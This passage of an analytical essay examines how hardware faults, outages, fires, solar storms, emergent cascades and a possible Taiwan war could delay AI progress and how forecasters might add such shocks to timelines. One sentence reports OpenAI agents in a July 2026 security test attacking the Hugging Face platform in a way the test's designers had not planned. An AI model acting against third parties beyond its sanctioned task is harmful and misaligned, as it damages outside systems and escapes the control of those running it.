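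Operators have therefore begun to check calculations during training, much of which consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. To check the product of two matrices, A and B, the software adds up each row of the answer. Adding up each row of B and then multiplying A by those totals should give the same results, and takes far less work than repeating the full multiplication. If the results differ by more than rounding can explain, the software repeats the calculation to confirm the error. Lei and colleagues combined this method with others that compare calculations the training software already performs twice. Together, these checks slowed training by 0.86%.

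Google instead repeats any training step that looks suspicious. It repeated about 0.25% of steps while training Gemini 2.5, and 6% of those, or about one in 6,700 of all steps, turned out to contain real hardware errors.

### What a wrong number does to a training run

Only three of the 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues recorded caused a visible failure. In the other 15, training continued with wrong numbers. A corrupted calculation can cause a visible failure if it produces a value that isn't a valid number, which then spreads through later calculations until training stops.

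*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) corrupted calculations in two small language models during training to see which errors last. Errors in several parts of the model caused a jump in the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but the effect faded as training continued. Errors in the calculations that decide which earlier words the model should attend to had little immediate effect on the loss, yet they left the largest difference at the end. An operator who watches only for sudden jumps could therefore miss the most lasting damage. Each run corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time in 1% of the training steps, far more than one faulty GPU usually would. The experiment is better evidence of which errors last than of how much they would harm a large model.

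Silent corruption also wastes engineers' time, because they usually suspect their own code first. In one case, engineers at ByteDance restarted training ten times from the same saved point. The loss jumped in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, then jumped again at different steps in later runs. A software bug would normally have caused the jump at the same step each time.

Zheng and colleagues estimated how much computing it would take to find a faulty GPU by simply repeating the work. The search would use 29% as much computing as the full training run if the fault affects one step in 1,000, and almost three times as much as the full run if it affects one step in 10,000. Their system repeats the original calculation on separate groups of machines and compares the results at certain points. Once it has isolated the faulty group, training resumes within an hour on the remaining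 machines.

Silent corruption stops a training run for hours when operators have good tools, but it can waste days or weeks of work when they don't. A stoppage of months would probably require a serious defect in most chips of a generation, forcing operators to replace them all while new chips were scarce. ByteDance, Google and Meta do not describe such a defect.

### The CrowdStrike update

The same software can run on millions of machines, so one mistake can stop them all within hours. CrowdStrike's security program watches for attacks and regularly receives new instructions over the internet. On 19 July 2024, the company sent Windows computers an update with 21 input fields, but the software on them expected 20. The program tried to read memory outside its permitted area, and Windows crashed, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). TechTarget's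 *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems repeatedly crashed and restarted.

CrowdStrike could correct the file centrally, but it acknowledged in *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) that some computers might not stay online long enough to receive the correction. Those computers needed a separate workaround, so the speed of recovery depended partly on how many technicians a company had. In a hypothetical company where each repair took 20 minutes, 50 technicians would need more than eight full working days to fix 10,000 machines.

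More than 97% of the Windows computers running CrowdStrike's software were online by 24 July, and about 99% were by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). These percentages are relative to the number online before the update and include computers that never crashed, so the percentage of crashed computers that had recovered by each date was lower.

For this danger, b was close to one for any two Windows machines that received the update, however far apart they were. A spare without CrowdStrike's software would have kept working. AI training clusters also depend on shared software. The checks at ByteDance also caught a bug in the company's training software that wrote outside its permitted memory, a mistake similar to CrowdStrike's. A faulty update to such software could stop a whole cluster for hours or days, but would be unlikely to stop it for months,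 because the processors would normally be undamaged and engineers could reinstall an earlier version.

### The fire in Daejeon

Reinstalling software can't fix machines that have burned. On 26 September 2025, a lithium battery exploded at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a data centre that runs many of the South Korean government's computer systems. Workers were replacing the backup batteries, which were there to keep the servers running during a power cut but also put them at risk of fire. The fire burned for nearly 22 hours.

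*Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* (Lee, 2025) reported that the fire directly damaged 96 core systems and that the government expected to need up to a month to restore them. Another 551 systems had shut down without direct damage, and the government had to restart them in sequence and check each one, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway*. About 85% of the 647 systems in the first count were therefore unavailable despite having no direct fire damage.

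That count was also too low, and nearly two weeks after the fire the government raised it from 647 affected systems to 709, of which 27% were working again (The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*). After three weeks, half were working, including 31 of the 40 in the most important category (The Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored*). All of them were working after 95 days (The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days*). The government had been developing a backup system spread across several regions, but it was not fully working when the fire started.

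A similar fire could stop an AI data centre for months. Rebuilding could take longer than it did in Daejeon if the fire destroyed thousands of advanced processors during a shortage. Unlike a software update, though, a fire seldom reaches a second site. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 50 data centres, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a fire this serious. The chance of at least one fire in a year is about 5%, but the chance of two or more is about 0.1%. The company would lose a small part of its computing power, unless it had concentrated its largest training run at the site that burned.

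### Solar storms and large transformers

A solar storm can affect data centres hundreds of kilometres apart through the power grid. The storm disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, which drives currents through long transmission lines and into transformers, which raise and lower voltage. Transformers work with alternating current, which flows equally in both directions. The storm's current flows mostly one way and overloads the transformer's magnetic core, so the transformer overheats and may fail. PNNL, an American government laboratory, describes the danger that one very large storm could make many transformers fail at once.

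The grid can also shut down before many transformers are damaged. Overloaded transformers consume more reactive power, which a grid needs to keep its voltage stable. In March 1989, a storm brought down the Hydro-Québec grid in Canada, cutting power to more than six million people, according to *Effects of Geomagnetic Disturbances on the Bulk Power System* (2012) by NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid. The grid collapsed in 92 seconds, according to Volkmann (2020), a consultant who wrote to the US energy regulator, but most customers had power again within about nine hours.

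People disagree about what a much larger storm would do. Electricity Forum's *This Week's Solar Flare Illuminates the Grid's Vulnerability* estimates that a repeat of the 1921 storm, which it calls a one-in-100-year event, could damage or destroy well over 300 of the largest transformers in the United States. With far too few spares, cities could be without power for many months or even years while manufacturers in Asia built replacements. At an illustrative rate of ten extra transformers a month, replacing 300 would take two and a half years.

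According to Power Magazine, NERC considered a loss of reactive power the most likely result of a severe solar storm and thought that only some types of transformer were at risk of damage. In that case, operators could restart most of the grid once conditions allowed. John Kappenman, an engineer who studies the effects of solar storms, disagrees. He argues that grids are becoming more vulnerable and that the industry has not adopted design rules to limit the currents.

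Volkmann also expects a long blackout, partly because the largest storm on record, the Carrington event of 1859, was part of a disturbance that he says would last ten days or more. He points out that a much smaller storm damaged a transformer at the Salem nuclear plant even though the Quebec grid collapsed within 92 seconds. Salem is in New Jersey, so the damage there is weak evidence that a quick collapse fails to protect transformers, but it does show that a storm can harm a transformer on a grid that keeps working.

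Recent experience partly supports NERC. In May 2024, a storm reached G5, the highest category on the usual scale, and the North American grid stayed stable with only isolated effects on large transformers, according to TRC Companies. But G5 has no upper limit, so it also includes much stronger storms. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, notes that solar storms rarely have significant effects on the grid but considers the severity of the risk unclear.

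If a storm like the one in 1921 comes once a century on average, the chance of one during the 33 months covered by *AI 2027* is about 2.7%. The chance of a blackout lasting years is lower, because such a storm might not destroy enough transformers to cause one. If the chance that it would destroy hundreds of them is 10%, the chance of both the storm and the damage is about 0.3%, rising to about 1.4% if the chance of such damage is 50%.

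On NERC's view, a severe storm would interrupt power for hours or perhaps days, and data centres with enough generator fuel could keep working. On the more alarming view, some regions would be short of electricity for months or years. Processors there would probably survive, but many would sit unused until new transformers arrived.

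## Failures that arise when working parts interact

In an emergent failure, every component behaves as designed, or nearly so, but the combination fails. Testing the parts one at a time won't reveal such a failure. Spain and Portugal, for example, lost their electricity on 28 April 2025 without a solar storm, a fire or a shortage of transformers. Most of the power plants that disconnected first did so because the voltage had become too high for their protective equipment. The CrowdStrike crash, by contrast, began with one faulty file, which a better test of that file could have caught.

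### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. By "normal" he meant that the structure of some systems makes accidents inevitable, not that they happen often. He attributed this to two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for components to interact in unplanned ways that operators can't see or can't immediately understand. Tight coupling means there is little slack between the parts, so a change in one quickly affects the others.

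Complexity makes a small fault hard to understand, and tight coupling lets it spread before anyone understands it. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* explains that Perrow defines a system accident as one caused by an interaction the designers had not anticipated.

Perrow doubted that extra safety devices would help, because each one adds new interactions. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow also thought that no organisation could properly manage a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. As Soule (2020) summarises the dilemma, tight coupling requires central authority and strict obedience to procedure, while complexity requires local operators who are free to improvise. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be extremely serious.

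### The reply from high-reliability research

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, including two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and electricity grid managers. They attributed the low accident rates to four practices: agreement throughout the organisation that safety matters as much as performance, a culture that combines central rules with local judgement, systematic learning from near misses, and plenty of redundancy. If they are right, organisation and training can overcome Perrow's dilemma.

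Dulac and colleagues reply that these cases don't test Perrow's theory, because the systems are neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into separate sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. But Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic, since redundancy is only one way to make a system safer. Engineers can simplify a design or put slack back into it, and a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing why the ship might sink.

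The two theories contradict each other less than they seem to. If 400 plants each had a 0.1% chance of a serious accident per year (an illustrative figure), each plant would average a thousand years between accidents, which sounds highly reliable, but the chance of at least one accident somewhere within ten years would be 98%. The theories still disagree about how far good organisation can lower the accident rate.

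To settle the dispute between Perrow and the high-reliability school, researchers would need accident rates, per flight or per hour of operation, for organisations that run the same technology in different ways. Large differences between well-run and badly run organisations would favour the high-reliability school. Perrow's theory predicts that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems will continue even under the best management, and that some added safeguards will cause accidents. Researchers would have to classify the systems beforehand, because it is easy to call a system complex after it has failed. They would also need long records because, as with Hutcheson's nine chip-industry disasters, a short record without a catastrophe is compatible with a high hazard rate. Without such data, much of the evidence comes from detailed accounts of single failures.

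### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. The staffs of two financial regulators, the CFTC and SEC, gave the official account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling about $4.1 billion worth of E-minis (75,000 futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index) to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. The company's program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

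That rule could create feedback. Volume rises when traders pass the same contracts quickly among themselves, even if few of them want to keep any. When volume doubles, the program sells twice as fast, although the market may be no better able to absorb the sales. Traders who normally buy and soon resell together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the company wanted to sell. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

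After thirteen and a half minutes, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and waiting buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of that morning's level. A safety mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report* (2010) credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. Prices stabilised as soon as trading resumed, which supports this account, although the exchange was praising its own mechanism.

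The pause didn't apply to individual shares, and some kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at least 60% above or below their 2:40 prices. By 3:08 the E-mini had recovered almost all of its loss.

Most of the parts worked as their owners intended. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders followed the same pattern during the crash as in the three days before it, though slower market makers changed their behaviour. In a 2014 version of the study, they concluded that the fast traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by getting their orders in ahead of everyone else's. The large seller's role is less certain. The data company Nanex argued that the seller's program never sold at the prices buyers were already offering, while other researchers found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which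 sell at those prices.

The exchange had the pause because it had foreseen that one automatic sale could set off another. Economists had foreseen something closer to the whole event. In a model Huang and Wang published in 2008, a sudden excess of sell orders overwhelms the market makers and causes a crash without any bad economic news. A reader of the paper would have known that such a crash was possible, but would have had no reason to expect one that Thursday afternoon.

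### The Iberian blackout of 2025

A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators found no single root cause for the Iberian blackout (ENTSO-E, *Expert Panel Final Report*, 2026). The central problem was voltage, which power plants help hold down by absorbing reactive power. Under Spanish rules, wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the electricity they generated. A plant that absorbed 10 units at full output therefore absorbed only 5 at half output, even if the voltage was rising.

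In the half hour before the blackout, the European grid went through two episodes of oscillation, in which power swung back and forth between regions. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage. Spanish operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, while the voltage was low. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) gives the rest of the sequence:

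| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise, and large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Plants in several regions disconnect, removing another 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
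| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and made more plants disconnect. The grid lost synchronism only 22 seconds after the Granada failure. At 12:32, about 42% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was still unconnected, and operators had to switch it on by hand. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

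More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. The first plants to fail had supplied about 2.5 GW, while the two countries lost 31.5 GW of demand, according to Digital Substation. Automatic schemes disconnected customers as designed, but they were built mainly to handle a shortage of generation and could not stop a cascade caused by high voltage. The cascade ended only when the Iberian grid had collapsed. The rest of Europe was almost unaffected because the lines to France had disconnected.

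Not every part had worked properly. *The SO presents its report* (2025), from Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, blamed plants that disconnected too early and others that failed to control voltage. Red Eléctrica said its planning always assumed that every plant would follow the rules. It had a reason to blame the generators, but the ENTSO-E panel found fault with generators, grid operation and the rules. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, but some plants only had to stay connected up to 435 kV. The grid and the plants could therefore all follow the rules and still leave no safety margin.

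Red Eléctrica also said that events had gone far beyond the N-1 criterion, under which a grid must survive the loss of any single element. This test covers one failure at a time because the number of combinations grows rapidly with each additional failure. A grid with 1,000 elements has 1,000 possible single failures, almost 500,000 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

People had foreseen several parts of the event. In January 2025 the Spanish regulator reported that voltages had come close to the permitted limits and sometimes exceeded them, according to Brussels Signal's *Spain ignored numerous warnings about blackouts due to renewables* (2025). In February, Red Eléctrica's parent company warned of "severe" risks of power cuts. The Jakarta Post's *Spain grid operator report warned of blackout risk from renewables* (2025) reports that the head of Red Eléctrica played this down after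 the blackout. The panel found that a 2024 incident in south-east Europe had very similar causes. However, journalists looked for such warnings after the blackout, and annual reports mention many risks that never materialise.

Three weeks before the blackout, control-room staff talked of a possible "tipping point", according to Catalan News' *Audio recordings reveal warning signs months before 2025 blackout*. They were worried that the grid had too little inertia, which is the resistance of heavy spinning machines to sudden changes in frequency. The danger was real, but they probably had the wrong mechanism, because the panel found in simulations that more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid. The panel called the blackout the first of its kind, so the interaction as a whole had no precedent on that grid.

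The high-reliability practices could have helped before that afternoon, for example if operators had checked every unexplained disconnection and found the wrong settings. Once the cascade began, operators had only 22 seconds, too little time for any training to help. The panel therefore recommended automatic reactors and plants that respond to voltage, which is closer to the redesign Dulac and colleagues advocate.

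### The Amazon Web Services outage of 2025

Part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, failed on the night of 19 October 2025, and engineers had hours to respond. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the trigger to the database service DynamoDB in northern Virginia. Other computers find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. One program regularly writes a new plan of addresses, and three copies of a second program, running in separate locations for safety, apply the plans.

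One copy was unusually slow that night. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it reached DynamoDB's main address, another copy installed a much newer plan there. Relying on its outdated check, the slow copy overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The faster copy then ran its routine clean-up, identified the plan as old and deleted it, which left DynamoDB with no addresses. AWS calls this a latent defect. Each copy had followed its instructions, and the failure required at least two of them, so the redundancy that protected the service also made the accident possible, as Perrow would have expected.

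Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., after a little over two and a half hours. By then, a second failure had built up. The system that starts new virtual computers keeps a temporary lease on each physical server, and many leases had expired because renewing them required DynamoDB. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew them all at once. The work took so long that requests timed out and rejoined the queue.

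An invented example shows how such a queue can stay stuck. Suppose 10,000 servers ask for leases at once, the system handles 100 requests a minute, and each request expires after five minutes. The first 500 succeed. The system then spends its time on requests that have already expired, while new attempts wait behind them and expire in turn. Fixing the original fault would not clear this backlog, because it now sustains itself. If engineers clear the queue and admit only 100 requests a minute, all the servers have leases within 100 minutes.

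AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other remedies, engineers limited incoming requests and restarted some of the machines, and by 5:28 every server had a lease. The backlog then moved to the system that connects new virtual computers to the network. Automatic health checks tested computers that were not yet connected, marked them as faulty and removed working capacity. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36. Most services were normal by 2:20 p.m., about fourteen and a half hours after the failure began.

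The AWS outage did not affect virtual computers that were already running, and most of the damage stayed in one region. But customers in every region had trouble logging in to one AWS database service for an hour and a half, because the service relied on a system in Virginia. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

The designers had written a check to stop an old plan from replacing a new one, but they had not foreseen a delay long enough to make the check useless. AWS already tested its systems at large scale, but after the outage it added a test of how the lease system recovers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier DynamoDB failure in the same region that also affected other services, so the broader kind of event was familiar. This case supports the high-reliability school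 more than the blackout does, because trained staff ended the outage by improvising carefully.

### Groups of AI agents

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps, increasingly work with other agents. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied groups of 24 to 200 agents. In each round, two agents each chose a name from a list, scoring points if the names matched and losing points if they didn't. An agent remembered only its own recent rounds and did not know that it belonged to a group. The groups still settled on a single name. Some names won much more often than others, even when agents tested alone had shown no preference. A small number of agents that always chose another name could overturn a settled choice, though the number needed varied widely between models.

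The experiment shows that a developer can test an agent, find no bias, and still get a biased group. Choosing names is harmless, though, and the experiment does not show how often real groups of agents would cause damage.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared single AI agents with four ways of organising several. Groups did better than single agents on work that divides into separate parts, such as financial analysis, but worse on tasks that required step-by-step planning. Mistakes grew more when agents worked independently than when a coordinating agent checked their results. A coordinator can therefore contain errors, but its failure may disrupt all the agents that depend on it.

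In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, an interaction the test's designers had not planned for. It was already well known that agents might influence one another, but that knowledge was not enough for the designers to predict what this group would do.

### What forecasters can predict

A simple model shows why the size of a cascade is easier to predict in general than in any particular case. Suppose that each failure directly causes m further failures on average, that the number varies at random, and that each of those can cause more. As long as m is below 1, the average cascade, including the first failure, contains 1/(1 − m) failures:

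| Further failures caused by each failure (m) | Average size of cascade | Chance that the first failure causes no others | Chance of 100 or more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | Less than 1 in a billion |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | About 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | About 7% |

When m, the average number of further failures that each failure triggers, rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the average cascade becomes only five times as large, but very large cascades go from practically impossible to occasional. As m approaches 1, the distribution of cascade sizes develops a heavy tail. Real blackouts show a similar pattern. Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004) found in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* that large blackouts in fifteen years of North American records were far more common than a bell curve would predict.

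Operators can estimate m from small cascades, which are common, and can watch for conditions that raise it, such as narrow voltage margins or long queues. The estimate can go out of date quickly because m depends on the state of the system and may be much higher at noon than at nine. In October 2025, Spain's regulator reported new voltage swings that were within the limits but could still trigger disconnections, according to Brussels Signal's *Spain at urgent risk of new blackout, grid operator warns* (2025). The report was a useful warning about risky conditions, but it didn't predict when a failure would happen.

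The first failure gives little indication of how many others will follow. Even when m, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes, is 0.9, about two in five first failures cause no others. An operator who knew m could expect one or two of the next hundred faults to grow into cascades of 100 or more failures, but could not tell which.

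## Adding shocks to a forecast

A forecaster who can't tell which failure will come next can still work out how much delay to expect from failures in general. They start with a forecast that assumes no disruption, add the shocks it leaves out, and get a new range of dates. The arithmetic is simple, but estimating the chance of a shock such as a war over Taiwan is harder, and so is checking that the original forecast doesn't already include it.

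### From one date to a range

The forecaster first writes down what the original forecast assumes, a step that is easy to neglect. The AI Futures Project's supplementary material implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but the team had not thought much about this, and some members were assuming the opposite. In its update for the second quarter of 2026, the team decided that its forecasts would describe what happens if AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, for example without government action to slow it. This condition is still ambiguous, because if an earthquake destroyed chip factories, progress could go as fast as the remaining chips allowed. A reader can't tell whether the condition rules out such an earthquake.

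The forecaster then lists the missing shocks and gives each a hazard rate and a delay. Suppose a breakthrough will arrive in five years if nothing goes wrong, and a war over Taiwan has a hazard rate of 5% a year. The chance of a war within the five years is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If a war always delays the breakthrough by 20 months, the average delay across all futures is 23% of 20 months, or about four and a half months.

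A short blockade might cause a delay of a few months, and the destruction of the factories a delay of several years, so the forecaster replaces the single figure with a distribution. If the delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 months, half of them last less than 14 months and about one in twelve lasts more than 50.

The list also needs a line for risks it doesn't name. Past surprises give a rough idea of the size of this risk, and here the forecaster guesses a hazard rate of 4% a year and an average delay of ten months. For a financial crisis that cuts off investment, the forecaster uses a hazard rate of 3% a year and the same average delay.

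A computer program then simulates the five years many thousands of times. In each run, it randomly chooses which shocks occur and how long each delay lasts, then adds the delays to the original date. The table shows the results in months from today. The 90th percentile is the date by which the breakthrough has arrived in 90% of runs.

| Version of the forecast | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
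|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disruption | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| War, always a 20-month delay | 64.5 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| War, delays that vary | 64.5 | 60 | 76 | 90 | 122 |
| War, financial crisis and unlisted risk | 67.8 | 60 | 86 | 98 | 129 |

With all three risks included, the mean moves by less than eight months, but there is a 5% chance of a delay longer than three years and a 1% chance of a delay longer than five and a half years. The median does not move, because no shock occurs in 54% of the runs. That result for the median depends on the original forecast being an exact date. If the forecaster thought the breakthrough equally likely in every month of the next ten years, a war with a fixed delay of 20 months would move the median by about four months.

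The simulation draws the shocks independently, although a war over Taiwan would probably cause a financial crisis as well. It also adds the delays together, but a company waiting for chips may lose little more time if it is also waiting for money. A better program would raise the chance of a financial crisis in the runs with a war and let the two delays overlap.

Finally, the forecaster publishes both versions. The one without shocks shows what the forecaster believes about the technology, and planners need the one with them. *AI 2027* is a partial precedent. Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote two endings partly because a single ending might have made the team look more confident than it was. Publishing both versions also makes later grading fairer, because if a war breaks out, critics can still check whether the forecaster was right about everything else.

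### Taiwan as a test case

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, argues that forecasters have neglected this step. The post must date from the first half of 2026, because it discusses a model that the AI Futures Project released at the end of December 2025 and gives Xi Jinping's age as 72.

The post points out that most AI forecasts treat a conflict over Taiwan as a conflict about AI. In one scenario, China doesn't blockade the island until 2034, and does so only in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI development. But China has other reasons to act. Its leaders regard Taiwan as part of China, and they may see the next few years as their best chance to take it before slower growth and an ageing population weaken China relative to the United States. Xi may also want to take the island in his lifetime. The Chinese armed forces are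 building special landing barges and practising landings with civilian ferries, and they hold exercises around Taiwan so often that one could quickly turn into a blockade. A war could therefore begin before the American or Chinese government pays serious attention to advanced AI.

According to the post, a forecaster may reasonably build a model without such shocks, but should say so clearly and should estimate the chance of a shock if it is significant.

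The post cites Manifold, where bettors put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. These markets apparently did not count a blockade, and bettors on other markets thought a more limited conflict was more likely. The post's author, who claims no expertise on China, thought 22% was a little high and had bet accordingly. Harms thought at least a blockade by August 2027 was decently likely, but was also writing as an AI researcher, so neither judgement can replace an estimate by specialists on China.

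To use the market's figures in a simulation, the forecaster has to convert them into hazard rates. The two prices imply a 15% chance of an invasion in 2028 or 2029. The chance of reaching 2028 without one is 78%, so the chance of an invasion in those two years, if none has happened by then, is 15/78, or 19%. That is about 10% a year. If the post appeared in January 2026, the 22% is equivalent to about 12% a year for the first two years. Both rates are at least twice the 5% in the worked example. At 10% a year, the chance of an invasion within five years is 41%, and a 20-month delay adds about eight months to the mean.

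Market prices go out of date quickly. If the risk of an invasion is a constant 12% a year, a year without one lowers the chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 from 22% to 12%, even if nobody learns anything new about China's intentions. A forecaster who copies the old price into a new forecast would put the risk at nearly twice what it should be.

The argument also depends on when advanced AI arrives. The post originally claimed that the forecasters behind *AI 2027* expected AI's rapid takeoff in the 2030s. Kokotajlo objected in the comments that this was misleading, and the author changed the claim to cover only some of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland have since shortened their timelines. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was mid-2028, and Lifland's was mid-2030. If the chance of an invasion is 11% a year from that month, it is about 23% by Kokotajlo's date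 and 39% by Lifland's. War is less likely to come before advanced AI on these timelines than on the longer ones, but the chance is still large enough that a forecast should say so if it leaves war out.

The length of the delay is less certain than the chance of war. The post takes its figure of 20 months from a report that estimated how long other firms would need to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a much more pessimistic discussion from 2022, in which world production of processors falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. A reader replied that the United States has reduced its dependence on Taiwan since then. Both figures describe chip supply. AI progress might be delayed less, because existing data centres would keep running, or more, as the earlier estimates of rebuilding times suggest.

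A war could also change how governments treat AI. The post suggests that leaders might realise AI's importance during the fighting and start secret national projects, or might order attacks on each other's fabs and data centres. Secret projects might speed AI up, while attacks would slow it down, so a careful forecaster would have the breakthrough arrive earlier in a few of the simulated wars.

### What the AI Futures models include

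The model that the post discusses, from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), already has some of what it needs to include shocks, because it runs many simulations with different values for its uncertain inputs. It also allows growth in computing power and staff to slow as companies reach the limits of chip production, investment, recruitment and energy, but these limits act gradually. A lower growth rate can match the average loss from shocks over many years, but it can't reproduce a year in which new chips stop arriving.

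Each forecaster then adjusts the results by judgement. Lifland moved his median for the automated coder about a year and a half, from late 2030 to mid-2032, and his 90th percentile 23 years, from 2062 to 2085. Shocks would change a forecast in a similar way, but Lifland made these changes mainly because of unknown limitations and mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo kept his median and widened the range in both directions, leaving a 6% chance that there is still no general AI in 2050.

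According to the Taiwan post, these adjusted forecasts do not mention a possible conflict. The timelines forecast published with *AI 2027* included a version that accounted for geopolitics and the economy, but it gave no details of the adjustment. Readers therefore cannot tell from either how much of the late tail came from war.

Since the second-quarter update, the model has explicitly simulated the leading company's training run, partly so that the team can test policies that would reduce available computing power. A user could represent a blockade by cutting the supply of computing power for 20 months, but would still have to specify the blockade's probability and date.

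### Counting the same shock twice

The main objection to adding shocks to a forecast is that past trends already include them. METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete go back to 2019, so they cover the pandemic and the chip shortage of 2021. If those events slowed AI, the measured trend is already slower, and a forecaster who extends it has already allowed for similar events.

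Suppose that AI's capabilities double every six months when nothing goes wrong, and that shocks delay progress by a total of six months over six years. In those 72 months the capabilities double 11 times instead of 12, so the forecaster measures a doubling time of about 6.5 months. Extending that trend for five years gives a little over nine doublings, the same progress as 55 months without shocks. The trend therefore already includes five months of delay, and adding five more for shocks of the same kind would count that delay twice.

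This works only if shocks in the past period were about as frequent and as large as they will be in the future. If the period was unusually bad, the trend is too pessimistic. The opposite error is more likely for rare disasters, because a short record usually contains none. If a war over Taiwan has a 5% chance of starting each year, there is a 74% chance that six years of data include no such war. The trend would contain no delay from a war, even though a forecaster who believed the 5% figure should expect an average delay of four and a half months in the next five years.

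The objection is also weaker when forecasters use a shorter record. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland relied largely on the faster trend since 2024, which began after the worst of the pandemic and the 2021 chip shortage. A forecaster using only those years may need to add some ordinary shocks as well as the extreme ones. It is unclear how many, because nobody has shown whether, or how much, the pandemic slowed AI research.

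Which shocks to add depends on the kind of forecast. Bettors in a market on the arrival date of general AI should already have considered a war, so adding one to the market's median date would count it twice. A forecast that explicitly excludes disruptions needs the full list of shocks. Lifland's forecast is between these, because its adjustment for unknown limitations may cover some of what another forecaster would call unlisted risk. He would need to separate unknown limitations from unlisted risk before adding an allowance for unlisted shocks.

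A forecaster can check whether each shock on the list occurred, at a similar size, in the period used to measure the trend. If it did, and about as often as expected in future, the forecaster can remove it from the list. A war over Taiwan stays on the list because none occurred in that period. A larger version of a familiar event also stays, such as a chip shortage three times as long as the last, but the forecaster should count only the delay beyond what the trend already includes.

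### Has *AI 2027* been slowed by shocks?

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was going at about 65% of the predicted pace. It gave reasons other than missing shocks for the slower pace, so the result is not strong evidence that scenario forecasts predict progress that is too fast because they leave shocks out.

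The graders scored each prediction by pace, so a measure that moved half as fast as predicted scored 0.5. Combining the scores by category gave 58% to 66%, depending on the method. The 15 individual predictions had a mean score of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power, and the graders did not want that subject to dominate.

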